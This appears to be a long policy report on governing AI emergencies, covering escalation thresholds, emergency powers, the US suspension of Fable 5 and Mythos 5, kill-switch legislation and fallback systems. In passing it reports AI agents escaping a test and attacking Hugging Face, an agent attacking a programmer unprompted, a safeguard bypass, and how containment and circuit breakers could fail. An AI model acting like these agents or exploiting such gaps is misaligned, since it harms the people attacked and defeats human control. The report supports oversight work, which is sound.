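The test can't show how often the framework would be wrong in use. Gomez and colleagues selected the ten incidents to cover different risks, so the finding that half led to escalation doesn't mean that half of all incidents would do so in practice. They also scored the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have scored them differently. Even ten correct answers on randomly chosen cases would prove little, because a framework that was wrong 26% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in 20. A better test would give several teams the same incidents,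 with only the information available on the first day, and measure how often they agreed.

### Why existing rules miss incidents

More usefully, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns in existing laws that cause *under-detection*, meaning that serious incidents never trigger a response. The laws they examine include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

Most triggers in these laws require confirmed harm, even for dangers that officials need to act on before harm occurs. A developer may see that a model has helped with a weapon, but it won't see what the user does next. The paper proposes escalating before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can observe both the danger and its consequences.

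A second weakness is that the laws assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but the whole episode was much worse.

Some thresholds are also impractical. The EU's definition requires a developer to determine whether it has infringed a law protecting fundamental rights, which it can't easily tell from its data. California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are clear but far too high to catch moderate incidents. DORA does better with several measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two EU countries.

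Finally, the laws are written for separate events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A condition like this has no clear start or end date. Treating it as an emergency would make the emergency permanent, but if it never counted as one, it could go unnoticed as it got worse.

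Gomez and colleagues borrow a method from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and only then set tolerances. An abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution would trigger escalation.

Suppose the 0.07% doubled in the week after a model update. Another 500,000 people would be at risk, and the developer could contain the problem by restoring the previous version. Chance would not explain the jump, because random variation would typically move a count of 500,000 by only about 700 if the cases were independent. But a change in how the developer measured risk could explain it, so officials would have to check that first.

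A drawback of this remedy is that it counts the first 500,000 people as part of the baseline. A backstop institution can use a tolerance to detect when something has changed, but a regulator still has to decide whether the baseline is acceptable. Developers also hold nearly all the data, and a company that sets its own baseline has little reason to set it low.

### The Hugging Face attack, gate by gate

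Gomez and colleagues finished their test before July 2026, so the framework was not designed around the Hugging Face attack. The answers below are estimates that depend on what the assessors know.

| Gate | 5 July, with OpenAI's internal evidence | 16 July, with Hugging Face's evidence | 20 July, with both companies' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Exclusion | None | None | None |
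| 3. Immediate escalation | Unclear. Agents had taken over an internal service, but OpenAI could take it offline. | No. The agent might have been obeying a criminal. | Yes. Agents had left the test and attacked another company. |
| 4. Pattern | Possibly, with the message board from June | None known | Not needed |
| 5. Severe harm | No | Probably not | Not needed |
| 6. Spread | No | Not known | Not needed |
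| 7. Irreversibility | No | Probably not | Not needed |
| 8. Near miss | Yes | Yes, since other companies were exposed to the same method | Not needed |
| **Result** | **Alert** | **Alert** | **Escalate** |

Gate 3 triggers escalation only on 20 July, when the companies established whose agents were involved. The harm alone would never have triggered it. But the near-miss gate produces an alert 15 days earlier, before the attack, when an outside expert could still have checked OpenAI's repairs.

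The result on 20 July depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If the gate used the strict definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the attack would probably lead only to an alert, because OpenAI blocked the test too quickly for it to count as loss of control. The ten-case test doesn't settle the meaning, because the espionage case led to immediate escalation even though people were directing Claude, while the coding agent that attacked a programmer on its own initiative led only to an alert.

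The gate therefore needs a criterion that a duty officer can check. For example, it could be whether an AI agent has taken significant actions on somebody else's computers against its developer's instructions. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach would both meet this test. Escalation only means that a more senior official reviews the case and can still decide that it isn't an emergency, so including the Medicare breach is less excessive than it may seem.

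### How sure officials need to be

Once a case has reached that official, the decision depends on how likely a real emergency is and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the net benefit of acting when it is, and C the cost of acting when it isn't. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C)

If needless action does 1 unit of harm and justified action does 19 units of net good, officials should act once the probability that action is justified reaches 1/20, or 5%. At that threshold they should act even though they expect to be wrong most of the time, just as a fire brigade answers alarms even though most are false.

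Real emergencies are so rare that even a good detection rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an institution receives 1,000 reports, of which two concern real emergencies. If its rule detects 95% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other reports, it will produce on average about ten false alarms and two correct ones.

| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
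| Alarm | 1.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 988.0 | 988.1 |
| Total | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

Only 1.9 of the 11.9 alarms, or 16%, are real. Acting on every alarm would still be right, because 16% is well above the 5% threshold, even though a newspaper could fairly report that the institution was wrong five times out of six. This conclusion depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the rate rose from 1% to above about 3.6%, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real, and acting on all of them would do more harm than good.

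Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the emergency doesn't grow too quickly. With a 16% chance that an alarm is real, acting immediately gains an average of 2.2 (0.16 × 19 − 0.84 × 1). If waiting a day would reveal the truth but reduce the benefit of acting, B, from 19 to 9.5, waiting would gain only 1.5, so acting immediately is better. If B fell only to 15, waiting would gain 2.4 and be better. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 28%. An agent that can turn one foothold into administrator access in under 13 hours could easily cause a larger reduction in a day.

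None of these values is known for AI, and B is especially hard to estimate because nobody has yet had to contain a major AI emergency. C also includes more than the immediate disruption. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility, while missed ones let harm accumulate unnoticed. If three needless shutdowns lead hospitals to ignore a fourth that is needed, part of the resulting harm should count toward C for the first three. The formula is still useful because officials who apply it must state which harms they are comparing, and it shows that no single level of proof suits every measure.

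### An alert before the declaration

Asking developers to search their logs is a small burden, while switching off a model that hospitals use could lead to deaths. If a shutdown would do 10 units of net harm in a false alarm (C) and 20 units of net good in a real emergency (B), its threshold is 33%, so an alarm with a 16% chance of being real doesn't justify it. An institution that could only declare an emergency or do nothing would have to choose between acting too soon and waiting too long.

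WHO's committee faced this choice in January 2020. Some members thought it was too early for a declaration, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The panel that reviewed the 2014 Ebola response had made a similar suggestion. Several governments supported the idea while negotiating the amendments, but the final text does not include it.

In an AI alert, responders could request information, preserve evidence, warn possible victims and put specialists on standby, without forcing anyone to switch anything off. The specialists could then check each alarm against different evidence, such as a cloud provider's records instead of the developer's. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real emergencies and 10% of the false alarms. Of the 11.9 alarms, 1.7 real ones and 1.0 false one remain, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises from 16% to 63%, which is high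 enough to justify the shutdown.

The second check rejects one in ten of the real emergencies that reach it, so overall detection falls from 95% to about 86%. It also works this well only if its mistakes are independent of the first rule's. Two teams that read the same corrupted logs will make the same mistake. The institution should therefore keep an alert open for a while after a negative check, and should be free to skip the check when harm is clearly under way.

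Officials who are afraid to declare an emergency could issue repeated alerts instead and still appear to be acting. The law should require them to decide within a short period, perhaps 24 hours, whether to declare an emergency, end the alert, or extend it with written reasons. Most alerts should also stay confidential, because a company has less reason to report a near miss if the report will quickly become public.

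### Who declares the emergency

A *technical panel* is best able to judge the evidence, and it has less to gain from the outcome than a politician or a developer. But experts need time to assemble and may disagree, as they did in January 2020. Few specialists in frontier AI are independent of the companies that build it. Mengesha proposes an independent panel with rotating members to choose the scenarios that organisations must plan for, and rotation would also help here. Even an independent panel would be poorly suited to decide whether a country should accept a day without its payment system, because that isn't a technical question.

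A *minister* has a better claim to make that decision, because ministers answer to parliament and can give orders to other parts of government. Ministers also have reasons to wait. In internal emails from 2014 that journalists obtained, WHO officials worried that declaring an Ebola emergency would anger governments and hurt their economies. A minister whose government had courted an AI company's investment would feel similar pressure. Another minister might declare an emergency to look decisive, or to punish a company the government disliked.

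An *automatic rule* is fast and can't be swayed by lobbying. It works where one number measures the danger, as when a stock exchange halts trading after prices fall by a set percentage. AI emergencies rarely have such a number, and a developer or an attacker who reads a published rule knows exactly how to stay below its threshold. The Health Regulations use automatic rules to require notification but never to declare an emergency. The false-alarm figures support this division, because a rule that is wrong five times out of six can reasonably trigger an alert but shouldn't shut down a hospital's software.

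The best arrangement probably uses all three at different stages. Fixed triggers would start an alert. The head of the institution could then declare an emergency alone, after giving the developer about an hour to respond, and the panel would have to confirm or end it within 48 hours. This is close to what WHO did in May 2026, but with less time for consultation. The minister would need to approve only measures that disrupt essential services, and a deputy should be able to give that approval at any hour.

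This still leaves the problem of 2014, when the person who could declare an emergency didn't put the question to the committee. A law could allow any two panel members, or the head of the national cyber agency, to demand a written decision within 12 hours. The head of the institution could still refuse to declare an emergency, but would have to sign the refusal and give reasons. In June 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said publicly that the Ebola epidemic was out of control. Under a rule like this, WHO might have had to decide that month instead of in August.

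## Giving the institution powers to intervene

Once officials have declared an AI emergency, they need the power to intervene. Financial authorities have had emergency powers for more than a century and have used them often enough to show which ones work. Like officials in an AI emergency, they may have only hours to act against a private firm that holds most of the information, and stopping the firm can do as much damage as letting it carry on.

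### The tools for failing banks

A sound bank can still run out of cash, because it lends money for years but promises to repay depositors on demand. Central banks therefore act as *lender of last resort*. In 1873 the British journalist Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule that they should lend freely to sound banks, against good collateral and at a high rate of interest, so that only those in need will borrow. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, can lend to any sound bank. It can lend to other firms only if at least five of its governors find that circumstances are "unusual and exigent". Since 2010 these loans have also needed the Treasury Secretary's approval, and the Fed has been barred from designing a loan programme to save one company.

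When a bank becomes insolvent, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, takes it over in a process called resolution. The FDIC often does this on a Friday and tries to have the bank open under a new owner on Monday. It must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. To spend more, it needs approval from two thirds of its own board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors, and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. A 2010 law requires similar approvals before the FDIC can take over a large financial firm that is not a bank. If the firm objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule, and the takeover proceeds if the court misses the deadline.

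Large banks must also file plans for their own failure, known as living wills. In April 2016 the Fed and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Wells Fargo had still not fixed its plan by December, so the regulators restricted its expansion. Without such a penalty, a bank has little reason to write a usable plan.

### What worked in 2008 and 2023

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of cash. No American authority could put an investment bank through resolution, so the Fed lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy it. In September a second investment bank, Lehman Brothers, found no buyer and went bankrupt. The panic spread to money-market funds, which many people used like savings accounts. The Treasury guaranteed the money-market funds using a fund that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar. Two weeks later Congress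 barred the Treasury from using it for such guarantees again.

That same month the FDIC closed Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, and sold it to JPMorgan at no cost to the insurance fund. Customers could use their branches the next morning. The FDIC had a legal procedure and staff who had used it on many smaller banks, whereas the officials dealing with Lehman had neither. But the bank's bondholders lost heavily, and some officials later thought these losses had frightened lenders to other banks.

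The next test came on 9 March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day and asked for about $100 billion more. The bank could have borrowed from the Fed, but it had pledged little collateral there, had not run a test loan in 2022 and couldn't transfer assets in time. It had filed its first living will only three months earlier. The FDIC closed it on Friday the 10th. By Sunday evening the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury had agreed to protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed that day, and the Fed had opened a new lending programme for all banks. Officials obtained the approvals in a weekend, though the process looks slow on paper, because the law already specified whose agreement they needed.

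These rescues also changed how banks and their creditors behaved. Many economists think the rescue of Bear Stearns led Lehman's creditors to expect a rescue too. The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura compared banks that the US government approved for aid in 2008 and 2009 with banks it turned down. The approved banks went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities, even though their official capital ratios improved, because the ratios did not distinguish between safer and riskier assets of the same type. After the 2023 rescues, some banks borrowed from the Fed's emergency programme and deposited the money back at the Fed at a higher rate, until the Fed raised the programme's rate in January 2024.

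### How stock exchanges halt trading

American exchanges stop all share trading automatically when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each halt trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced the first version of these rules after the crash of October 1987. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and each time the market reopened the same day.

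A badly placed limit can cause the event it is meant to stop, as happened with China's stock market circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The limits were so close together that investors who saw the first halt hurried to sell before the second one locked them in. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator withdrew the rule after less than a week.

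### What AI can borrow from finance

| Financial tool | AI equivalent | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lender of last resort | Reserve computing power and engineers, lent to sound organisations that lose their AI supplier | A central bank can create money at once, but nobody can create data centres or engineers in an emergency |
| Resolution | Temporary control of a developer's systems | A bank's loans keep their value under a new owner, but a model may be useless or dangerous without the staff who run it |
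| Living will | A tested plan for shutting down each model | Banks know where their assets are, while developers may lose track of copies |
| Trading halt | Automatic limits on what AI agents can do | One price index measures a crash, but no single number measures an AI emergency |

The living will is the easiest to copy. A developer's plan would list where each model is running (including internal copies), how long it takes to stop, and which customers would lose an essential service. Such a list would have been useful to OpenAI in July 2026, when it shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack and then found another copy days later. Silicon Valley Bank's untested credit line suggests that developers should also have to practise the shutdown.

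Resolution is the hardest power to copy because an authority that took over a frontier developer would depend on its existing engineers, who could resign. A narrower power to place an official inside the company, with the right to see everything and veto a restart, would achieve most of the same purpose.

### A ladder of measures

An AI institution needs measures ranging from mild to severe, because officials whose only option is to shut everything down will hesitate to act. The table is based on the arrangement suggested earlier, in which the head of the institution declares an emergency and a minister approves any measure that disrupts essential services.

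| Measure | Who carries it out | What a mistaken order costs | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to provide information and preserve evidence | Developer or cloud provider | Staff time | Duty officer, during an alert |
| Restriction on one capability or group of customers | Developer | Some legitimate work, such as security testing | Head of the institution |
| Suspension of a model | Developer and cloud providers | A service that hospitals or banks may need | Head, and the minister if essential services depend on it |
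| Halt to training | Developer | Research time and money | Head of the institution |
| Control of computing capacity | Data-centre and cloud companies | Unrelated services on the same machines | Minister |
| Shutdown of networks or power | Telecoms and power companies | Lives, and much of the economy | Head of government |

Responders shouldn't always use their powers in order of severity. Halting training disrupts the public very little, so an official might reasonably order a halt before suspending a model that doctors use.

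Gruetzemacher ranks measures in three severity classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt, from a single facility at most in Class 0 to widespread power cuts in Class 2. Gruetzemacher expects few cases just above Class 0, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. But the classes are a poor guide to public harm. Suspending a popular model would count as Class 0 even if thousands of businesses stopped working, because no data centre would have to close.

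Gruetzemacher also proposes that authorities move up a class once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the stronger measures would cause. This keeps the response proportionate but can make it much too late. Suppose an agent has done $1 million of damage, the total doubles every day, and a network shutdown would cost $1 billion. The damage passes $1 billion after 10 days. A shutdown then brings the total loss to about $2 billion, while a shutdown after 3 days would have kept it to about $1 billion. Authorities should instead compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would prevent. That damage is harder to estimate, because the agent might have stopped on its own after 4 days.

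### Automatic halts and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit breakers for accidents would work at three levels. A company can limit how quickly its AI agents make decisions or require a person to approve some of them. A national authority can prepare to separate networks or stop AI systems across a whole sector. Governments can also agree in advance on simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. Companies and governments could build many of these now with little political difficulty, because power grids and nuclear reactors already have similar devices.

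Gruetzemacher wants a breaker to disconnect the system by default if the breaker itself is compromised. That is right for an agent with access to the open internet, but disconnecting software that runs a ventilator could kill the patient, so that software should fall back to something simpler. After a halt, systems would restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until engineers have checked them.

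In Gruetzemacher's planned escalation against a hostile system, each stronger step would need approval from more senior officials, and each measure would stay in place until the authorities had verified that the threat was gone. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because the response to a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher allows an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people can no longer carry out a shutdown. It is hard to see how anyone could test such a trigger, and an attacker who learned its threshold could use it as a weapon.

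Officials often can't tell at first whether an accident or an adversary caused an incident, so circuit breakers could stop a system in either case, but only a person should be able to restart it.

### Last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what a government could do about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world and threatened imminent catastrophe. It covers options that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

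None of these options is dependable. An electromagnetic pulse would disable hospitals, water systems and the responders' own equipment along with the target, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack. Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult. The internet has no central switch, and thousands of separate organisations run parts of it. A partial shutdown might slow the AI system, but copies could survive elsewhere, and payments and food deliveries would start to fail within days.

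The AI tools would do less immediate damage but are hypothetical. One would find the rogue system and delete it, and another would copy itself to compete with the rogue system for computing power. Gruetzemacher points out that the first tool would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which would leave responders with two systems to worry about. Vermeer is also unsure that the second tool could compete successfully. The less drastic measures therefore have to work, because the most drastic ones may fail and would do terrible harm even if they succeeded.

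### The powers that exist today

Since August 2026 the **European Commission** has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, and have experts evaluate the model. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that disobeys faces the fines described earlier.

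On paper, these powers cover the first three rungs. But they suit an investigation that takes weeks, and the relevant articles contain no emergency timetable. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, so the Commission might have had to argue about jurisdiction before intervening.

The **United States** has strong emergency laws, but Congress wrote them for other purposes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions, but only to deal with a threat that comes largely from abroad. An agent that escaped from an American company's own servers would not obviously qualify. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President prioritise government orders and allocate scarce goods and services for national defence. Responders could use it to obtain computing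 power, but it is poorly suited to making others stop using theirs. In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering provisions to order developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Communications Act lets the President close wire communications facilities when war threatens the country, but it is uncertain how far this power extends to the internet.

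The **United Kingdom** has the broadest power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of communications, energy, money or health services, so a severe AI failure would qualify whatever its cause. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property, but ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. British governments have been reluctant to use the act, and in 2020 they dealt with COVID-19 through public-health law and new legislation instead. The act also can't compel a developer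 in California, where many of the relevant engineers would be.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the clearest example of a government switching off an AI model, the United States used export-control law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

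At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including businesses with no foreign staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether their own software called the models automatically.

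#### Whether the danger justified it

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. The company also warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026).

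Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration as Fable. If so, suspending Fable denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran those tests in defence of its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials also had to decide on 12 June, before anyone had compared the models. An outside laboratory could probably have done so in a few days, and Anthropic could have blocked only security-related requests in the meantime.

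#### Whether the law allowed it

The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Using the second provision to cover every foreign person worldwide was unprecedented.

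The more basic problem was whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. For years the department had advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was insufficient.

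Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government defence that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the answers. The essay argues that this defence would probably fail, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules exclude finished programs from the relevant definition. It finds the emergency economic powers an even weaker basis, partly because they exempt "informational materials". Rozenshtein was somewhat more favourable and called the legal framework plausible, at least on its face, but he criticised the lack of standards and urged Congress to write some.

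The order had its effect without first needing a court decision. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline.

#### How it ended

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let American organisations it had approved use Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models, again. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restrictions on that model. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it ended.

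By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also rejected more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about misuse. These results are useful, but the original letter had not specified what Anthropic must do to have the controls lifted, so the company had to negotiate their removal.

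The case shows that an American official can stop a frontier model within hours by writing to one company. It also shows the drawbacks of improvising. The measure was aimed at foreigners because the law behind it was about foreigners, but for technical reasons it affected everybody. It also barred some of the engineers who might have fixed the fault. A restriction on one capability would have matched the danger better, but export law offered no obvious way to order one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The dispute was therefore more about how the state used the power than whether it should have it.

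### A law written for the purpose

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a more orderly alternative on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the model down entirely. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and the government would then verify this.

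A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That may not be enough to deter a large company, since one with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day.

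The bill's triggers need more work than its procedure. The Secretary could act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", which is too late to stop an agent that is about to cause harm. Incidents include deaths and large losses, but also any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, which could include many harmless malfunctions. Events during "structured testing" don't count, so OpenAI might have argued that the Hugging Face attack was exempt. The June order probably wouldn't have met the bill's triggers, because researchers had found a weakness but no incident had occurred. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August.

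### Where orders don't reach

All of these laws work only if somebody can obey the order. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and neither the developer nor a government can recall them all. Officials could tell websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. This would hinder large-scale use, because the biggest models need expensive hardware, but it would do little to stop someone running a smaller model on a private computer. One of the models that matched Fable's demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. Against a model like that, responders would do better to repair the vulnerable software than to try to remove every copy of the model.

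When an AI system runs abroad, the country it is harming can make its network operators block the system's traffic and tell its hospitals and banks to disconnect. These measures can limit the damage, but they leave the system running, and an agent that can rent new servers will soon reappear at a different address.

Even at home, the government usually depends on the developer to carry out an order. In June, Anthropic's engineers decided how to comply because only they knew what their systems could do. If officials had known in advance that the company couldn't sort users by nationality, they might have written a different letter. An institution should find out before a crisis which restrictions each developer can apply and how quickly.

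The institution should also have a second way to stop a model, in case the developer refuses, makes a mistake or has lost control of its own network. The company that owns the data centre is the obvious candidate, since it can disconnect machines without the developer's help. Many developers rent their computers, so a contract or a law could oblige the owner to act on an emergency order and to practise doing so. This second route is less useful when the developer owns the data centre. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

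## Keeping essential services running and restoring them

The US government took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, too soon for many hospitals or banks to depend on it. If they had relied on it for two years, shutting it down could have delayed treatment and stopped payments, and officials might not have done it. As more essential services adopt an AI system, a shutdown would do more harm, and the threat of one becomes less credible. A provider that serves half a country's hospitals can expect officials to hesitate before shutting it down, much as a very large bank can expect the government to rescue it.

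### The CrowdStrike outage

The best measurements of a sudden failure in widely used software come from July 2024. At 04:09 UTC on the 19th, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on customers' Windows computers. Machines that received it crashed, and many could not restart. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

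Withdrawing the update did not repair machines that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them one at a time, often by typing in a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

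*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by checking which of their internet services responded. The researchers detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as medical imaging and fetal monitoring. Of the outages timed by scanning internet addresses, 58.1% ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours. The researchers couldn't see from outside whether staff had found a workaround, and they did not measure harm to patients.

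The financial estimates are rougher. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the 500 largest American companies except Microsoft. It puts direct losses at $1.94 billion in health care, $1.15 billion in banking and $860 million at six airlines, but only $36 million at 130 manufacturers. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published these figures within five days of the outage. Its chief executive put the worldwide loss at about $15 billion, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion*.

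Delta Air Lines later reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in costs, according to Fortune (2024). Together, these are nearly two thirds of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines, so the estimate may have been too low. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, while other airlines recovered much sooner from the same faulty update. The length of an outage therefore depends on the customer's preparations as well as the supplier's.

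Most customers reach an AI provider's models over the internet, and the provider can redirect their requests centrally. It could therefore restore service faster than CrowdStrike did, provided it has somewhere safe to send those requests.

### A weaker system in reserve

A *safe fallback* is a weaker, trusted system kept ready to take over when a dangerous one is switched off. The obvious candidate is the provider's previous model, but for some tasks the fallback could be a rival's model, ordinary software or trained staff.

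Suppose a bank uses a provider's newest model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are conspiring to launch one. The provider alerts the bank and sends the bank's requests to an older model, with instructions rewritten for that model. The older model will miss more attacks, so the bank calls in security staff to check its work. Both companies have agreed on these steps and practised them beforehand.

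The provider has to keep the older model working, with enough computers to serve its critical customers. Suspending the new model frees the computers it ran on, but if it might have tampered with them, responders will want to isolate them and preserve the evidence rather than reuse them. The customer has to keep its software compatible with the older model and its staff able to work without either model. A regulator should decide which uses need this protection, since some, such as AI tutoring, can be interrupted for three days. Without a requirement, providers would probably do too little, because they would pay for idle capacity that mostly benefits other people.

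A provider could test the switch by sending a small share of real requests to the older model every month, and all of a customer's requests for a few hours each year. The tests need to include unusual requests. CrowdStrike traced its outage to a template with 21 fields, in a program that supplied only 20 values. The company's tests and earlier updates had worked because they accepted any value in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value. The first update that required a specific value there crashed the machines.

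Falling back to an older model will not help if it shares the new model's flaw. CrowdStrike's customers could stay one or two versions behind on its main program, but CrowdStrike acknowledges that this option did not cover the kind of update that failed, so customers who had chosen it crashed too. AI models from one developer may share training data, code and weaknesses, and Anthropic found in its own tests that much weaker models could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. If the danger is a method of misuse, responders should try that method on the fallback before they switch. A model from another developer is less likely to share the flaw, but its developer may not have the capacity to serve thousands of new customers on the same day.

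The two models could also fail together because they run in the same place. A series of technical faults at Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to much of the internet, caused a 15-hour outage in October 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. And if the older fallback model is easier to fool, attackers could raise a false alarm to get everyone moved onto it.

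### What the rules on hospital generators require

Hospitals already keep a fallback for electricity. American hospitals that accept federal insurance payments must follow national standards that require backup power to reach life-protecting circuits within 10 seconds of a power cut. Staff must run the generators under load for 30 minutes every month and for four hours every three years. The rules require backup power only for essential circuits, which hospitals must separate from the rest so that a generator of reasonable size can carry them.

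Rules for AI could copy the time limit, the tests under load and the separation of essential work. A hospital might need a replacement within minutes for software that checks drug doses, but could do without automatic letters to patients for a week. The main difference is that an older model gives worse answers, while a generator's electricity is as good as the grid's. Doctors who don't know about the switch may trust the older model too much, so their screens should show a clear warning.

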